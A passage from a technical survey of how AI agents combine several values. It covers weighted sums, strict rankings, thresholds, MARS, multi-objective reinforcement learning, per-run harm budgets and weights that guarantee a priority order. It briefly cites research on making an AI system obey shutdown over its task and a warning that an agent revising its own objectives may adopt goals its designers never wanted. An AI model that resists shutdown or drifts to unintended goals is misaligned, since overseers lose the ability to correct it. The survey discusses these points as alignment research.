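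If the second value only breaks ties on the first, it has hardly any influence when scores are finely measured, because exact ties almost never happen. Treating differences below, say, 0.05 as ties gives it more influence but can create a cycle. Suppose care ranks above safety, and three options have care scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 and safety scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The second option beats the first on safety and the third beats the second on safety, but the first beats the third on care. Rounding all scores to fixed steps avoids the cycle, but it can treat nearly equal scores, such as 0.849 and 0.851, as different.

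**Thresholds, then maximisation.** The designer sets a minimum for one value and maximises another among the options that reach it:

$$\text{maximise } A_1(e) \ \text{ among options with } \ A_2(e) \geq t$$

Requiring safety of at least 0.4 rules out A, and B then wins because it offers more care than C. No amount of care makes up for safety below the threshold, and safety beyond it doesn't count, so C's 0.9 gives it no advantage over B. The winner depends heavily on the threshold. A wins if it is 0.2 or lower, B if it is above 0.2 and up to 0.5, and C if it is above 0.5 and up to 0.9. Above 0.9 no option qualifies, so the robot needs a second rule.

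**Maximising the worst score.** The rule, often called *maximin*, picks the option whose lowest score is highest:

$$\text{maximise } \min\big(A_1(e), A_2(e), \dots, A_m(e)\big)$$

B wins because its lowest score is 0.5, while the lowest scores of A and C are both 0.2. High scores on other values cannot compensate for a low score on the worst one. The rule would therefore choose an option that scores 0.51 on both care and safety over one that scores 0.50 on care and 1.00 on safety, giving up 0.49 on safety to gain 0.01 on care. In this plain form, the rule also has no weights, so it makes the same choice for a person devoted to care as for a person devoted to safety.

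### What a change of units does

If another programmer wrote the safety module, all the safety scores might be 10 times as large, even though the building, the crew and the weights stayed the same.

| Rule | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 on care and 0.4 on safety | A | C |
| Strict ranking, care first | A | A |
| Strict ranking, safety first | C | C |
| Safety of at least 0.4, then most care | B | A |
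| Highest worst score | B | A |

The weighted totals are now 1.34 for A, 2.30 for B and 3.72 for C. Multiplying the safety scores by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the safety weight by 10, which leaves care with about 13% of the total weight. Maximin, by contrast, now depends only on care, because care is the lowest score of every option, and it selects sending the crew in at once. The threshold rule also fails, because every option now clears 0.4, but raising the threshold to 4 fixes this. Only strict ranking is unaffected, because it never compares scores on different values.

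As with the two routes, a weight is an exchange rate that only makes sense for particular units. The usual remedy is *normalisation*, which puts all the scores on a common scale first. Zurek and Mokkas, in *Modeling value-based reasoning for autonomous agents* (2017), use

$$\text{score} = \frac{p - \text{min}}{\text{max} + \varepsilon - \text{min}}$$

where $p$ is a physical quantity such as transfer speed and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the score below 1. For quantities where less is better, they subtract the result from 1.

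This removes the effect of the unit, but the result now depends on which minimum and maximum the designer uses. Suppose the robot takes them from the available options. Ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$, A scores 1 on care and 0 on safety, while C scores 0 on care and 1 on safety. With weights of 0.6 for care and 0.4 for safety, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add option D, driving away, with raw scores of −0.5 on care and 0.5 on safety. The robot would never choose D, because B is just as safe and much more caring. But D lowers the minimum for care, which raises C's care score from 0 to 0.5 and its total from 0.4 to 0.7, so the robot now chooses C instead of A.

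The end points should therefore stay fixed across all runs, for example at the worst and best results the environment can produce. A person can then set a weight by judging how much it is worth to go from the worst to the best level of care, compared with doing the same for safety. Designers don't always know the extremes in advance. In their later work, Zurek and Mokkas give a quantity above the known maximum a score halfway between the old maximum's score and 1, and they admit that this distorts the scale.

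### MARS: addition inside layers

Published designs often mix these rules. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, combines strict ranking with addition in the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS). The designer sorts the values into layers called strata. MARS compares two actions in the top stratum first and moves down only if they tie. Within a stratum it adds up the scores, with or without weights, so action $a$ beats action $b$ if

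$$\sum_{v \in S_k} w_v I_a(v) > \sum_{v \in S_k} w_v I_b(v)$$

where $S_k$ is the highest stratum in which the two sums differ. The impact $I$ is 1 if the action promotes the value, −1 if it demotes it and 0 otherwise.

Badea's example is an old case from the argumentation literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to survive. Carla, who is also diabetic, has insulin in her house, and Hal could take it without her knowledge.

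| Action | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A selfish Hal puts only his own life in the top stratum and takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives there and property below. Each action then sums to 0 in the top stratum, so property breaks the tie and he leaves the insulin. He does not have to decide whose life matters more, because MARS does not require a complete ranking of the values. Badea counts this as an advantage.

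A small change in weights can change the result, though. If Hal's life has a weight of 1.01 and Carla's a weight of 1, the top stratum no longer ties, so Hal takes the insulin and property has no influence. Lower strata matter in MARS largely because impacts of −1, 0 and 1 produce many ties. Badea allows finer impacts to represent degrees of promotion, but they would make ties rare and leave most decisions to the top stratum. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) applies a similar idea to whole plans. One version counts how many values a plan satisfies at each priority level and compares the counts from the top down, which also keeps ties common.

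MARS can also evaluate a stratum by preferring the action that demotes the fewest values, or by treating the stratum as satisfied once an action promotes any value in it. Badea fed MARS the inputs of several earlier systems and found that, with a suitable evaluation model, it gave the same results. This shows that MARS is flexible, but it is little evidence that its choices are right, because the person choosing the evaluation model already knew the desired answer. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* describes choosing an aggregation method as value-laden, much like choosing an ethical system, because different methods plausibly favour different stakeholders. Carla, for example, keeps her insulin under one arrangement of the strata and loses it under the other.

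### A value profile that filters actions

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses a threshold for every value. It calls these thresholds weights, but they don't trade off against each other as the weights in a sum do. A higher weight means a stricter standard, so someone who gives taste a low weight drinks both good and bad coffee, while someone who gives it a high weight rejects the bad coffee.

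The agent scores each proposition (a statement that can be true of the world, such as "the door is locked") on each value. A proposition passes if none of its scores is below the agent's threshold. In one example, the thresholds are 1 for a value Q and 2 for a value P:

| Proposition | Score on Q (minimum 1) | Score on P (minimum 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | Fails |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
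| p3 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | Passes |

(According to the article's prose, the agent has higher requirements for Q, but the article's numbers and program code set the higher threshold for P.) p1's surplus on Q does not make up for its shortfall on P.

Wyner and colleagues add this filter to STRIPS, a classic planning language in which each action lists the facts it requires, makes true and makes false. The agent may use an action only if every proposition it makes true is acceptable. Suppose that p1 is unacceptable but already true, and the goal is p4. The filter excludes any action that would achieve p4 but also bring about p1, but it permits a plan that achieves p4 and leaves the existing p1 alone. If p1 meant "the fire exit is blocked", the agent could not block the exit itself but could leave it blocked.

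A stricter version requires each action to remove any unacceptable fact it depends on. This version still permits the plan, because none of the plan's actions depends on p1. A designer who wants the agent to clear the exit has to make clearing it a goal.

The design is *satisficing*, meaning that it looks for results that are good enough instead of the best. Wyner and colleagues defend this by observing that one beer may promote happiness, but eight bring a hangover. They leave the problem of choosing among the plans that pass for later work. In the rescue example, thresholds of 0.3 on both values leave only B. Thresholds of 0.2 leave all three options with no way to choose among them, and thresholds of 0.6 leave none.

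Another weakness is that a proposition automatically passes on any value for which the agent has no assessment. This is convenient for irrelevant facts, but it also lets unfamiliar dangers through. A cautious designer would reverse the default for values such as safety. Wyner and colleagues ran the filter as a program on their own small examples, which tests the logic but not whether the filter works on thousands of propositions.

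### Weights that depend on the situation

Someone opening a web page on a phone usually cares more about transfer speed than about the battery, until the battery is nearly empty. Zurek and Mokkas (2021), in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, conclude that constant weights are far from how people reason. They replace each weight with a *weight function*, which turns a value's alignment score into its contribution to the decision. Their function for a battery level $v$ between 0 and 1 is

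$$f(v) = \begin{cases} 0.1v & \text{if } v \leq 0.2 \\ 1.6v - 0.3 & \text{if } 0.2 < v \leq 0.45 \\ 0.1v + 0.45 & \text{if } v > 0.45 \end{cases}$$

Falling from 90% to 60% lowers the contribution by only 0.03, while falling from 45% to 20% lowers it by 0.40. (The function also jumps just above 45%, from 0.42 to about 0.495, although their definition requires weight functions to be continuous.)

The program combines two contributions $x$ and $y$ into $x + y - xy$ instead of simply adding them, then combines the result with the next contribution in the same way. In one example, staying at home contributes 0.5 through productivity and 0.4 through saving money, which combine to 0.70. Going to a party contributes 0.6 through fun and 0.4 through seeing friends, which combine to 0.76, so the agent goes to the party.

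The formula keeps every total below 1, but it also favours lopsided options even more than addition does. It is the same as $1 - (1-x)(1-y)$, so it multiplies the shortfalls, and one excellent score nearly cancels a bad one. Using the rescue scores directly as contributions gives A and C 0.92 each and B 0.75. To match them, B would need about 0.72 on both values, compared with only 0.55 under an equally weighted sum.

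The battery function alone cannot stop the device from draining its battery. Suppose one file upload method contributes 0.9 through speed but drains the battery until the battery contributes only 0.02. Its combined score is about 0.90. A gentler method that contributes 0.6 through speed and 0.42 through the battery scores about 0.77, so the device chooses the first method.

Minimum levels solve that problem, and Zurek and Mokkas include them. In one mode, the agent must reach a minimum on every value and then maximises a single key value. Their example is a pair of smart glasses that photographs objects in an industrial setting and backs up the pictures to a server. The glasses choose an encryption method, a key length, a compression level and a network. The values are security, picture quality and speed, with security as the key value. Heavy compression is ruled out because it scores 0.2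 on picture quality, below the minimum of 0.5. Two of the settings that reach all three minimums tie for the highest security score, 0.999, and differ only in the network. The program breaks the tie with the combined score and chooses the faster network.

This order seems sensible for a device with one overriding purpose. It requires the designer to choose and justify a minimum and a weight function for every value, whereas a weighted sum needs one number per value. The example is a calculation with invented functions, so it does not show that people would be happier with the glasses' choices than with those of a simple sum.

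### Three ethical theories as designs for agents

*Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) uses the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to compare the designs that follow from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. In summer, each agent can work or play. In winter, an agent that worked has surplus food and can feast on it or give it to an agent that played and will otherwise starve.

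A consequentialist agent, much like a chess program, needs a utility function and a search through future states. The function is hard to choose. If it measures only pleasure, the agent favours a short, happy life of play. To justify putting life first, Bench-Capon uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food comes before belonging and personal fulfilment. In effect, this adds a strict ranking to a consequentialist design.

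The designer of a deontological agent deletes forbidden actions, such as playing in summer, from the list of available actions, so the agent cannot break the rule or even consider breaking it. Electronic marketplaces already work this way by offering participants only legal moves.

Bench-Capon found few if any agents built on virtue ethics and proposed a design for one. The agent constructs arguments for and against each action and resolves them with a ranking of values or needs. The ranking expresses the agent's character. For instance, an agent is selfish if it ranks its own less basic need above someone else's more basic one.

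All three designs can get the ant to work in summer. They differ when something happens that the designer did not foresee, such as the grasshopper arriving with a gun. The consequentialist ant's model does not include guns, so it refuses to share and is shot, which makes its choice wrong by its own standard. The rule-following ant is also shot, though it did nothing wrong by its rules. An ant that accepts arguments from others can respond to the threat by handing over the food, but it can also fall for a bluff.

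Bench-Capon recommends deleted actions for small, closed systems and utility with search for large but well-defined problems. Ranked values with arguments suit situations that the designer cannot fully anticipate. They also give the most useful explanations, because an agent that ranks its values can name the preference behind a bad decision. An injured party learns very little from being told that the agent maximised its expected utility.

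Bench-Capon compared the three designs only in a thought experiment. Deleted actions and utility search do well when the designer knows every state and action, as the designer of a simulated environment does. Testing them in simulation could therefore make both look more reliable than they would be outside it.

### Wrongs that nothing outweighs

A weighted sum can only give a forbidden act, such as lying, a large penalty, and enough gains will outweigh it. If a lie to a rescue crew scores −100 and each minute saved for one person scores 0.1, with equal weights, the sum favors lying when it saves one minute for each of 1,001 people. A larger penalty only raises the number of people required, so a weighted sum cannot satisfy anyone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve.

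Weighted sums are *Archimedean*, which means that enough small amounts always exceed any given large one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drop this property so that an AI system will shut down when told to, however valuable its unfinished task is. They rank the shutdown instruction strictly first, making obedience to it count infinitely more than anything in the task.

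Ranking a value first has a different effect from forbidding an act. A robot whose top value is "as few lies as possible" should tell one lie to stop two other people from lying, whereas a robot whose designer has removed lying from its possible actions will not lie even to prevent a hundred lies. People who believe in absolute duties usually mean something closer to removing the action.

Under a strict ranking of values, a tiny difference in risk can decide the whole choice. A robot that puts the crew's survival first will never send them into a rescue, because waiting is always slightly safer. The designer will probably respond by allowing some risk, perhaps one death in 10,000 rescues, but setting that figure means trading care against safety, which the ranking was meant to avoid.

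Hard constraints can also conflict. Requiring at least 0.6 on both care and safety excludes all three rescue options, and any fallback, such as choosing the smallest violation, still requires comparing the two values. Constraints also need exceptions, as in Bench-Capon's example of a driver who must cross to the wrong side of the road to avoid a pedestrian. A car whose designer has deleted that action will hit the pedestrian, and nobody can list every such case in advance.

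Constraints probably work best as a short list of forbidden acts that the designer can describe precisely. An agent can usually obey all of them at once by doing nothing. Constraints that require good outcomes, such as a minimum level of care, are much more likely to conflict with each other.

### Values without a common measure

A different objection is that some values can't be put on one scale. *Ethics2vec* (2025) calls criteria incommensurable when they come in different units, and normalisation at least makes it possible to calculate with them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the stronger claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. There would then be no correct weights, so more careful estimation would not help.

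Wang's analysis suggests that options can be comparable even when the values involved differ in kind. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may have a clear preference between any two baskets of them. The choice is harder when the options themselves are incommensurable, which Wang defines as neither being better and the two not being equal. The standard example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother.

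The *small-improvement test* separates such cases from ordinary ties. If the student were indifferent, a slightly greater contribution to the war would settle the matter, but it doesn't. A weighted sum fails this test because a small improvement breaks the tie. With equal weights, A and C tie at 0.55, and raising A's care score from 0.90 to 0.91 makes A the winner, even though a person torn between the trapped victim and the crew would still be torn.

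One technical reply is to replace the single total with a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. The simplest version keeps the whole Pareto front, but this rarely rules out any option in a difficult choice. In the rescue, it keeps A, B and C. Wang adds that it cannot separate hard choices from easy ones. In a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both options would be on the front, because giving up the cake is a loss on one value.

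The front also does not distinguish between two reasons for having no preference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) separates *conflict*, such as choosing between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers, from *indifference*, such as choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag. A coin toss is a fine way to decide in cases of indifference but seems a poor one in cases of conflict.

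Wang explores a more discriminating partial order. The agent holds several permissible sets of weights and prefers one option to another only if it scores higher under every set. Suppose every care weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. At 0.4, C beats A by 0.62 to 0.48, and at 0.6 the result is reversed, so the agent has no preference between them. Raising A's care score to 0.91 doesn't change this, so the method passes the small-improvement test. A, B and C still score higher than driving away at every permissible weight.

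Somebody has to set the limits of the permissible range, and the result depends on them. With care weights from 0.4 to 0.6, neither A nor C beats B unanimously, although no weight ranks B first. The designer has to decide whether to keep such an option. If the range narrows to 0.45 to 0.55, both A and C beat B unanimously, so B drops out.

Gaps in the preferences can also lead an agent to harm itself over several steps. An agent that holds the improved version of A might swap it for C and then swap C for the original A, because it has no preference between C and either version. It ends up with something worse than it had. To prevent this, the agent has to remember what it gave up.

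*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes another way to resolve the dilemma, which is to examine the options more closely before comparing the values. "Send the crew in at once" covers many plans, and one of them, perhaps entering through a side window, may be better on both care and safety than anything considered so far. The agent then doesn't need an exchange rate between the two values. However, the search may not find such a plan, and a trapped person may not have time for it.

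An agent that still has no preference must act anyway, and Wang lists three options: hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or let the agent revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Handing the choice to a person works when there is time. In a study Wang describes, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donor livers in the United States, discarded those that were worse than others on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. Revising its own objectives could let an agent solve the problem in a more human way, but Wang warns that the agent may adopt objectives its designers never wanted.

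Random picking is quick, and over many decisions it also spreads the risk. If a robot settles every tie between A and C in favour of A, the crew bears the risk every time. None of the four rules can account for this imbalance when scoring each rescue separately. Flanigan and Si show that priorities such as proportionality and equal treatment concern the whole pattern of decisions, so what they require in one case can depend on the others. To share the danger fairly, the robot would need a record of past rescues, just as uHelp's give-and-take rule needs a record of past favours.

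## Training agents to follow weighted values over many steps

The rescue robot in the previous section made a single choice. Most agents act repeatedly, and each action changes what they can do next, so they need to compare whole courses of action.

The standard model for decisions over many steps is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error in such an environment. The agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward.

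To train an agent on several values, designers replace the single reward with a *reward vector*, which has one entry for each value. Each entry is the alignment score that the grounding gives to an action in a state. A weighted sum with fixed weights then turns the vector into a single reward for each step, and any standard algorithm can look for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

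### The best first step and the best plan

Suppose the robot weights care at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, and the rescue takes three steps. The crew can go in immediately or prop up the entrance first.

| Step | Go in at once (care, safety) | Weighted | Prop up first (care, safety) | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.40 | −0.4, 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4, −0.1 | 0.20 |
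| 3 | 0.1, −0.9 | −0.30 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.2, −1.3 | 0.20 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.40 |

A robot that looks only one step ahead sends the crew in, because that earns an immediate reward of 0.40 and propping up the entrance earns 0. In step 3, the unsupported entrance collapses on the crew. A trained agent instead estimates the total reward from an action and everything that follows it. After enough simulated rescues, its estimate for sending the crew in falls to 0.20 and its estimate for propping up the entrance rises to 0.40, so it props up the entrance first, despite the lower immediate reward.

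Most algorithms also *discount* the future, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. This keeps totals finite in tasks that never end, but it can also understate late harm. With a factor of 0.7, the collapse counts for about −0.15 instead of −0.30 when the robot plans its first step. Going in at once then totals 0.32 and propping up the entrance totals 0.24, so the robot sends the crew in. The choice switches at a factor of 0.8, even though the values, scores and weights stay the same.

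*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) uses a discount factor of 0.7 in its firefighting environment. One plan it evaluates puts out the fire before evacuating four people. With this discount, the last rescue counts for only 8% of its full score. The plan's alignment with proximity is 0.12, whereas the plain average over its eight steps is 0.51.

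Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave discounting out of their basic definition and suggest adding it when people want to prioritise short-term alignment. This seems right, because the discount factor is a judgement about how much later effects matter. It should be documented alongside the weights.

### Which policies the weights can reach

Policies, like single options, have a Pareto front, which is based on each policy's expected total on each value. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the front from the *convex hull*, the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for at least one set of weights. Training with fixed linear weights can only produce policies on the hull.

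The gap between the two sets matters if policies are deterministic, so that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. In the one-off rescue, the middle option, with 0.5 on both care and safety, was on the front, but no weights made it win. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example of the same problem and recommends *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is 0.9 on both values and the weights are equal, sending the crew in and waiting for the engineer each fall short by 0.7 on one value. The middle option wins because it falls short by only 0.4 on each.

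A robot that chooses at random, sending the crew in on half of its missions and waiting on the other half, averages 0.55 on both values, which beats the middle option on both. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a proof that the achievable averages form a convex set, one without dents, when all stationary policies are allowed, including random ones. Linear weights can then find the whole front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for long-run average costs, the best policy even under a non-linear rule is a mixture of a few deterministic policies, no more than the number of objectives.

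However, the robot that flips a coin never carries out a balanced rescue, because the crew bears most of the danger on half of its missions and the trapped person does on the other half. Linear weights are enough when only the average across missions matters.

### Averages that hide bad runs

Suppose one agent kills one animal in each of ten runs, and another kills ten animals in a single run and none in the other nine. Both average one kill per run, so a weighted sum penalises them equally. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that this is the wrong way to count ethical harm, because good conduct in one run does not help a creature harmed in another.

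Let $G$ be the list of totals from one run, one for each value, and let $u$ be the rule that turns the list into a single number. A designer can average the runs and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each run and then average:

$$u(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(G)]$$

The two are always equal for a weighted sum, but they can differ if the rule is non-linear. Singh and colleagues use a rule with a budget of violations per run. The agent gets credit for its game score only while it stays within the budget, and it also loses a little credit for each violation.

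Such a rule is awkward to train on, because standard algorithms assume that the rewards for each step add up to the quantity the agent should maximise. Singh and colleagues solve this by rewarding each step with the change it makes to $u$ of the running totals, so that the rewards add up to $u$ of the whole run. The agent also has to see the running totals, since a second kill matters much more when the first has used up the budget.

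They tested the method in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. In one task, killing a cow, bat or snail was a violation, and the agent could eat plants instead. Without any ethical penalty, it killed at least one such animal in 95% of its runs. The table compares three agents with similar game scores, each based on about 2,400 runs:

| Training method | Mean game score | Runs with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of runs |
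|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill in each run | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Penalty adjusted to meet an average limit | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed linear weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed weight also had the highest average violation rate, about 1.8 times that of the agent with the per-run budget, so its worse performance would have been visible from the averages alone. The adjusted penalty is a better comparison because its average rate was almost the same as the per-run budget's. The difference there is real but small. The gap was much larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could harvest. In that task, 55% of runs with the adjusted penalty had more than one violation, compared with 10% with the per-run budget. But Singh and colleagues consider this a weaker test, because the agent had little incentive to use its budget, and one of their training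 runs collapsed.

An agent with linear weights also received the running totals, but its worst runs did not improve. This suggests that the gain comes from the rule, not the extra information. Even so, an agent with a budget of one kill is allowed to kill once, and it did so in about half of its runs.

Discounting also introduces error, because the step rewards add up exactly only without it. A discount factor of 0.99 lowered the agent's score by about 3 points in the killing task but improved its results in the wood task, so a designer can't correct for the error by always adjusting in the same direction.

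Per-run budgets are unnecessary for values where a good run makes up for a bad one. Singh and colleagues give the example of a limit on power use, where the long-run average is the right target. The 2025 critique *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends combining methods, using reward vectors together with minimum thresholds, constraints and risk-sensitive objectives.

### Weights that a user can change after training

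An agent trained on one set of weights can follow only that set. Storing a separate policy for every set quickly becomes impractical as the number of values grows. With weights that sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, three values allow 66 combinations and five allow 1,001.

The alternative is to train a single neural network policy that takes both the current state and the weights as input. The training program keeps changing the weights, so the network learns how behaviour should vary with them. After training, a user can raise the weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent acts differently without retraining. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained several networks of this kind and obtained a continuous range of policies. One of them outperformed the comparison methods on a robot control task. *Multi-objective Reinforcement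 Learning* (2024) describes a language model conditioned in a similar way on preference weights for three objectives.

These policies have the same limits as the rule they were trained on. The 2024 networks used weighted sums, so no choice of weights reaches the policies in a concave part of the Pareto front. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the result depends on which weights are sampled during training. If training rarely sampled safety weights above 0.9, a cautious user who chooses 0.95 may get a policy that behaves poorly from lack of training rather than from caution. Testers should therefore check extreme weights as well as moderate ones. Users can also weight only the values in the reward vector, so adding another, such as privacy, means training again.

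### Finding weights that guarantee a priority order

People often find it easier to rank values than to weight them. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues start from a ranking and calculate weights that make an ordinary learning agent follow it. They treat the agent's own task as one more value, achievement, which cannot be ranked first. They call a policy *ethical* if it does best under a strict ranking of the values, in which lower-ranked values only break ties.

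This may seem impossible, since a large enough gain on a lower value can outweigh any penalty in a weighted sum. But in a finite environment the possible gains have a ceiling. Take two values, safety and achievement, and fix the weight on achievement at 1. If $\pi^*$ is the ethical policy, the weight on safety has to exceed

$$\max_{\rho} \frac{V_{\text{ach}}(\rho) - V_{\text{ach}}(\pi^*)}{V_{\text{safe}}(\pi^*) - V_{\text{safe}}(\rho)}$$

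where $V$ is a policy's expected total on a value and $\rho$ runs over the policies that are less safe than $\pi^*$. The fraction is the achievement a policy gains for each unit of safety it gives up. With finitely many deterministic policies, one of these fractions is the largest, and any weight above it works. For more values, the proof combines the lower-ranked ones into a single reward and repeats the argument.

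Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate the weights in three steps:

1. Compute the part of the convex hull that contains every policy that is best for some set of positive weights.
2. Sort these policies by the ranking of the values and take the first. This is the ethical policy.
3. Find weights under which it beats all the others.

The third step is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem in which the target and all the constraints are linear:

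$$\text{minimise } \ w \cdot V(\pi^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot V(\pi^*) \geq w \cdot V(\pi) + \varepsilon$$

for every other policy $\pi$ from step 1, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive margin. All the weights must be positive, and the weight on achievement is 1. The program looks for small weights because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that ethical rewards cost the designer something. Once the designer has the weights, the agent can learn from the combined reward with any standard algorithm and doesn't need to know that there were several values.

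### The simulated car

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method with a car on a small grid. At each step the car moves up, left or right at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells. It gains 14 points of achievement for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 points of comfort for driving over a bumpy cell. Pedestrians choose at random between two crosswalks and sometimes stop, so the car can't predict exactly where they will be. Safety ranks first, followed by comfort and then achievement.

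The first step of the method found 14 policies. These are the ethical one and the one that maximises achievement alone:

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement only | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |

The paper's prose appears to swap the comfort and safety scores of the second policy, but its definition of the vector gives the order shown here. The linear program returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With these weights, a car using Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, learned the ethical policy. It gave up 4 points of achievement and caused no collisions. Because safety scores are never positive, an expected safety total of 0 means that the policy never hits anyone in the simulation.

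The weights are in the reverse order of the ranking. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.43 for achievement, 0.33 for comfort and 0.24 for safety, which is supposed to come first. They work because a collision subtracts 10 points and the agent cannot gain enough achievement on the map to make the risk worthwhile. The instruction to keep the weights small had no effect in this case. The ethical policy scores 0 on comfort and safety, so its total is 6 whatever their weights are, and much larger weights would have been equally good solutions.

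This makes the solution fragile. With a safety weight of 0.55, a collision subtracts 5.5 points from the combined reward and saving one step adds 1, so the car maximizes its reward by accepting a collision risk of up to 18% to arrive one step earlier. Its current map offers no such trade, but if a new shortcut saved one step at a 10% risk of hitting someone, a car that continued to learn with the same weights would take it. A designer who expects the map to change should recalculate the weights or choose a safety weight well above the minimum.

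### Conditions and cost

The guarantee assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent sees the complete state, and that its learning reaches the optimum. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) call these assumptions strict and say they severely limit how far the approach scales. The proof also does not cover an agent that has nearly finished learning, and the second-best policy may be much less ethical than the best.

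Computation is a further limit. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it in WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. These are the average times for grids seven cells wide:

| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Adding a value to WalkRoom also enlarges the grid, so the table overstates the effect of the values themselves on computing time. From four values to seven, the time grew about 3,000-fold and the number of states 343-fold, so the time per state grew roughly ninefold. Still, almost all the configurations with more than seven values took over ten hours, so Schwartz's full list of ten would be impractical in all but tiny environments. Nearly all the time goes into computing the convex hull. If people change their ranking, the designer can reuse the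 hull and repeat only the last two steps, which take milliseconds. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the car's learned behaviour differs with the ranking.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a search. They first train agents directly on the priority order, using an extension of the kind of algorithm that *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, to get a reference for how ethical the behaviour can be. They then choose a weight, train new agents with it and compare the ethical scores. If the new agents' score is close enough to the reference, the researchers try a lower weight; otherwise they try a higher one, halving the search interval each time. They search for a weight instead of deploying the reference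 agents because they want an environment in which other people's agents also learn to behave well, whatever algorithm those people use.

The test was a game with more than $10^{64}$ states, in which five agents gather apples and need 40 each to survive. Some gather efficiently and others cannot survive without donations. An agent that donates loses 1 point and gains 0.7 points of beneficence, so the weight on beneficence has to exceed about 1.43 for a donation to increase the agent's total weighted reward. With two efficient agents, the search found a weight of 2.5, and all five agents survived in 100% of runs, compared with 10% without ethical rewards. With four efficient agents, it found a weight of 1.72, and all five survived in 98% of runs, compared with 66% without ethical rewards. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual rewards and barely improved their ethical ones.

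The guarantee no longer holds for the search, and the acceptance test compares only ethical scores. In the version with four efficient agents, the remaining agent, the weakest, averaged −18.1 on its own objective, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. Agents lose a point for every step they spend below the survival threshold, so this agent probably went hungry for longer, even though the group passed the test and nearly always survived.

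### Rewards that miss the intended value

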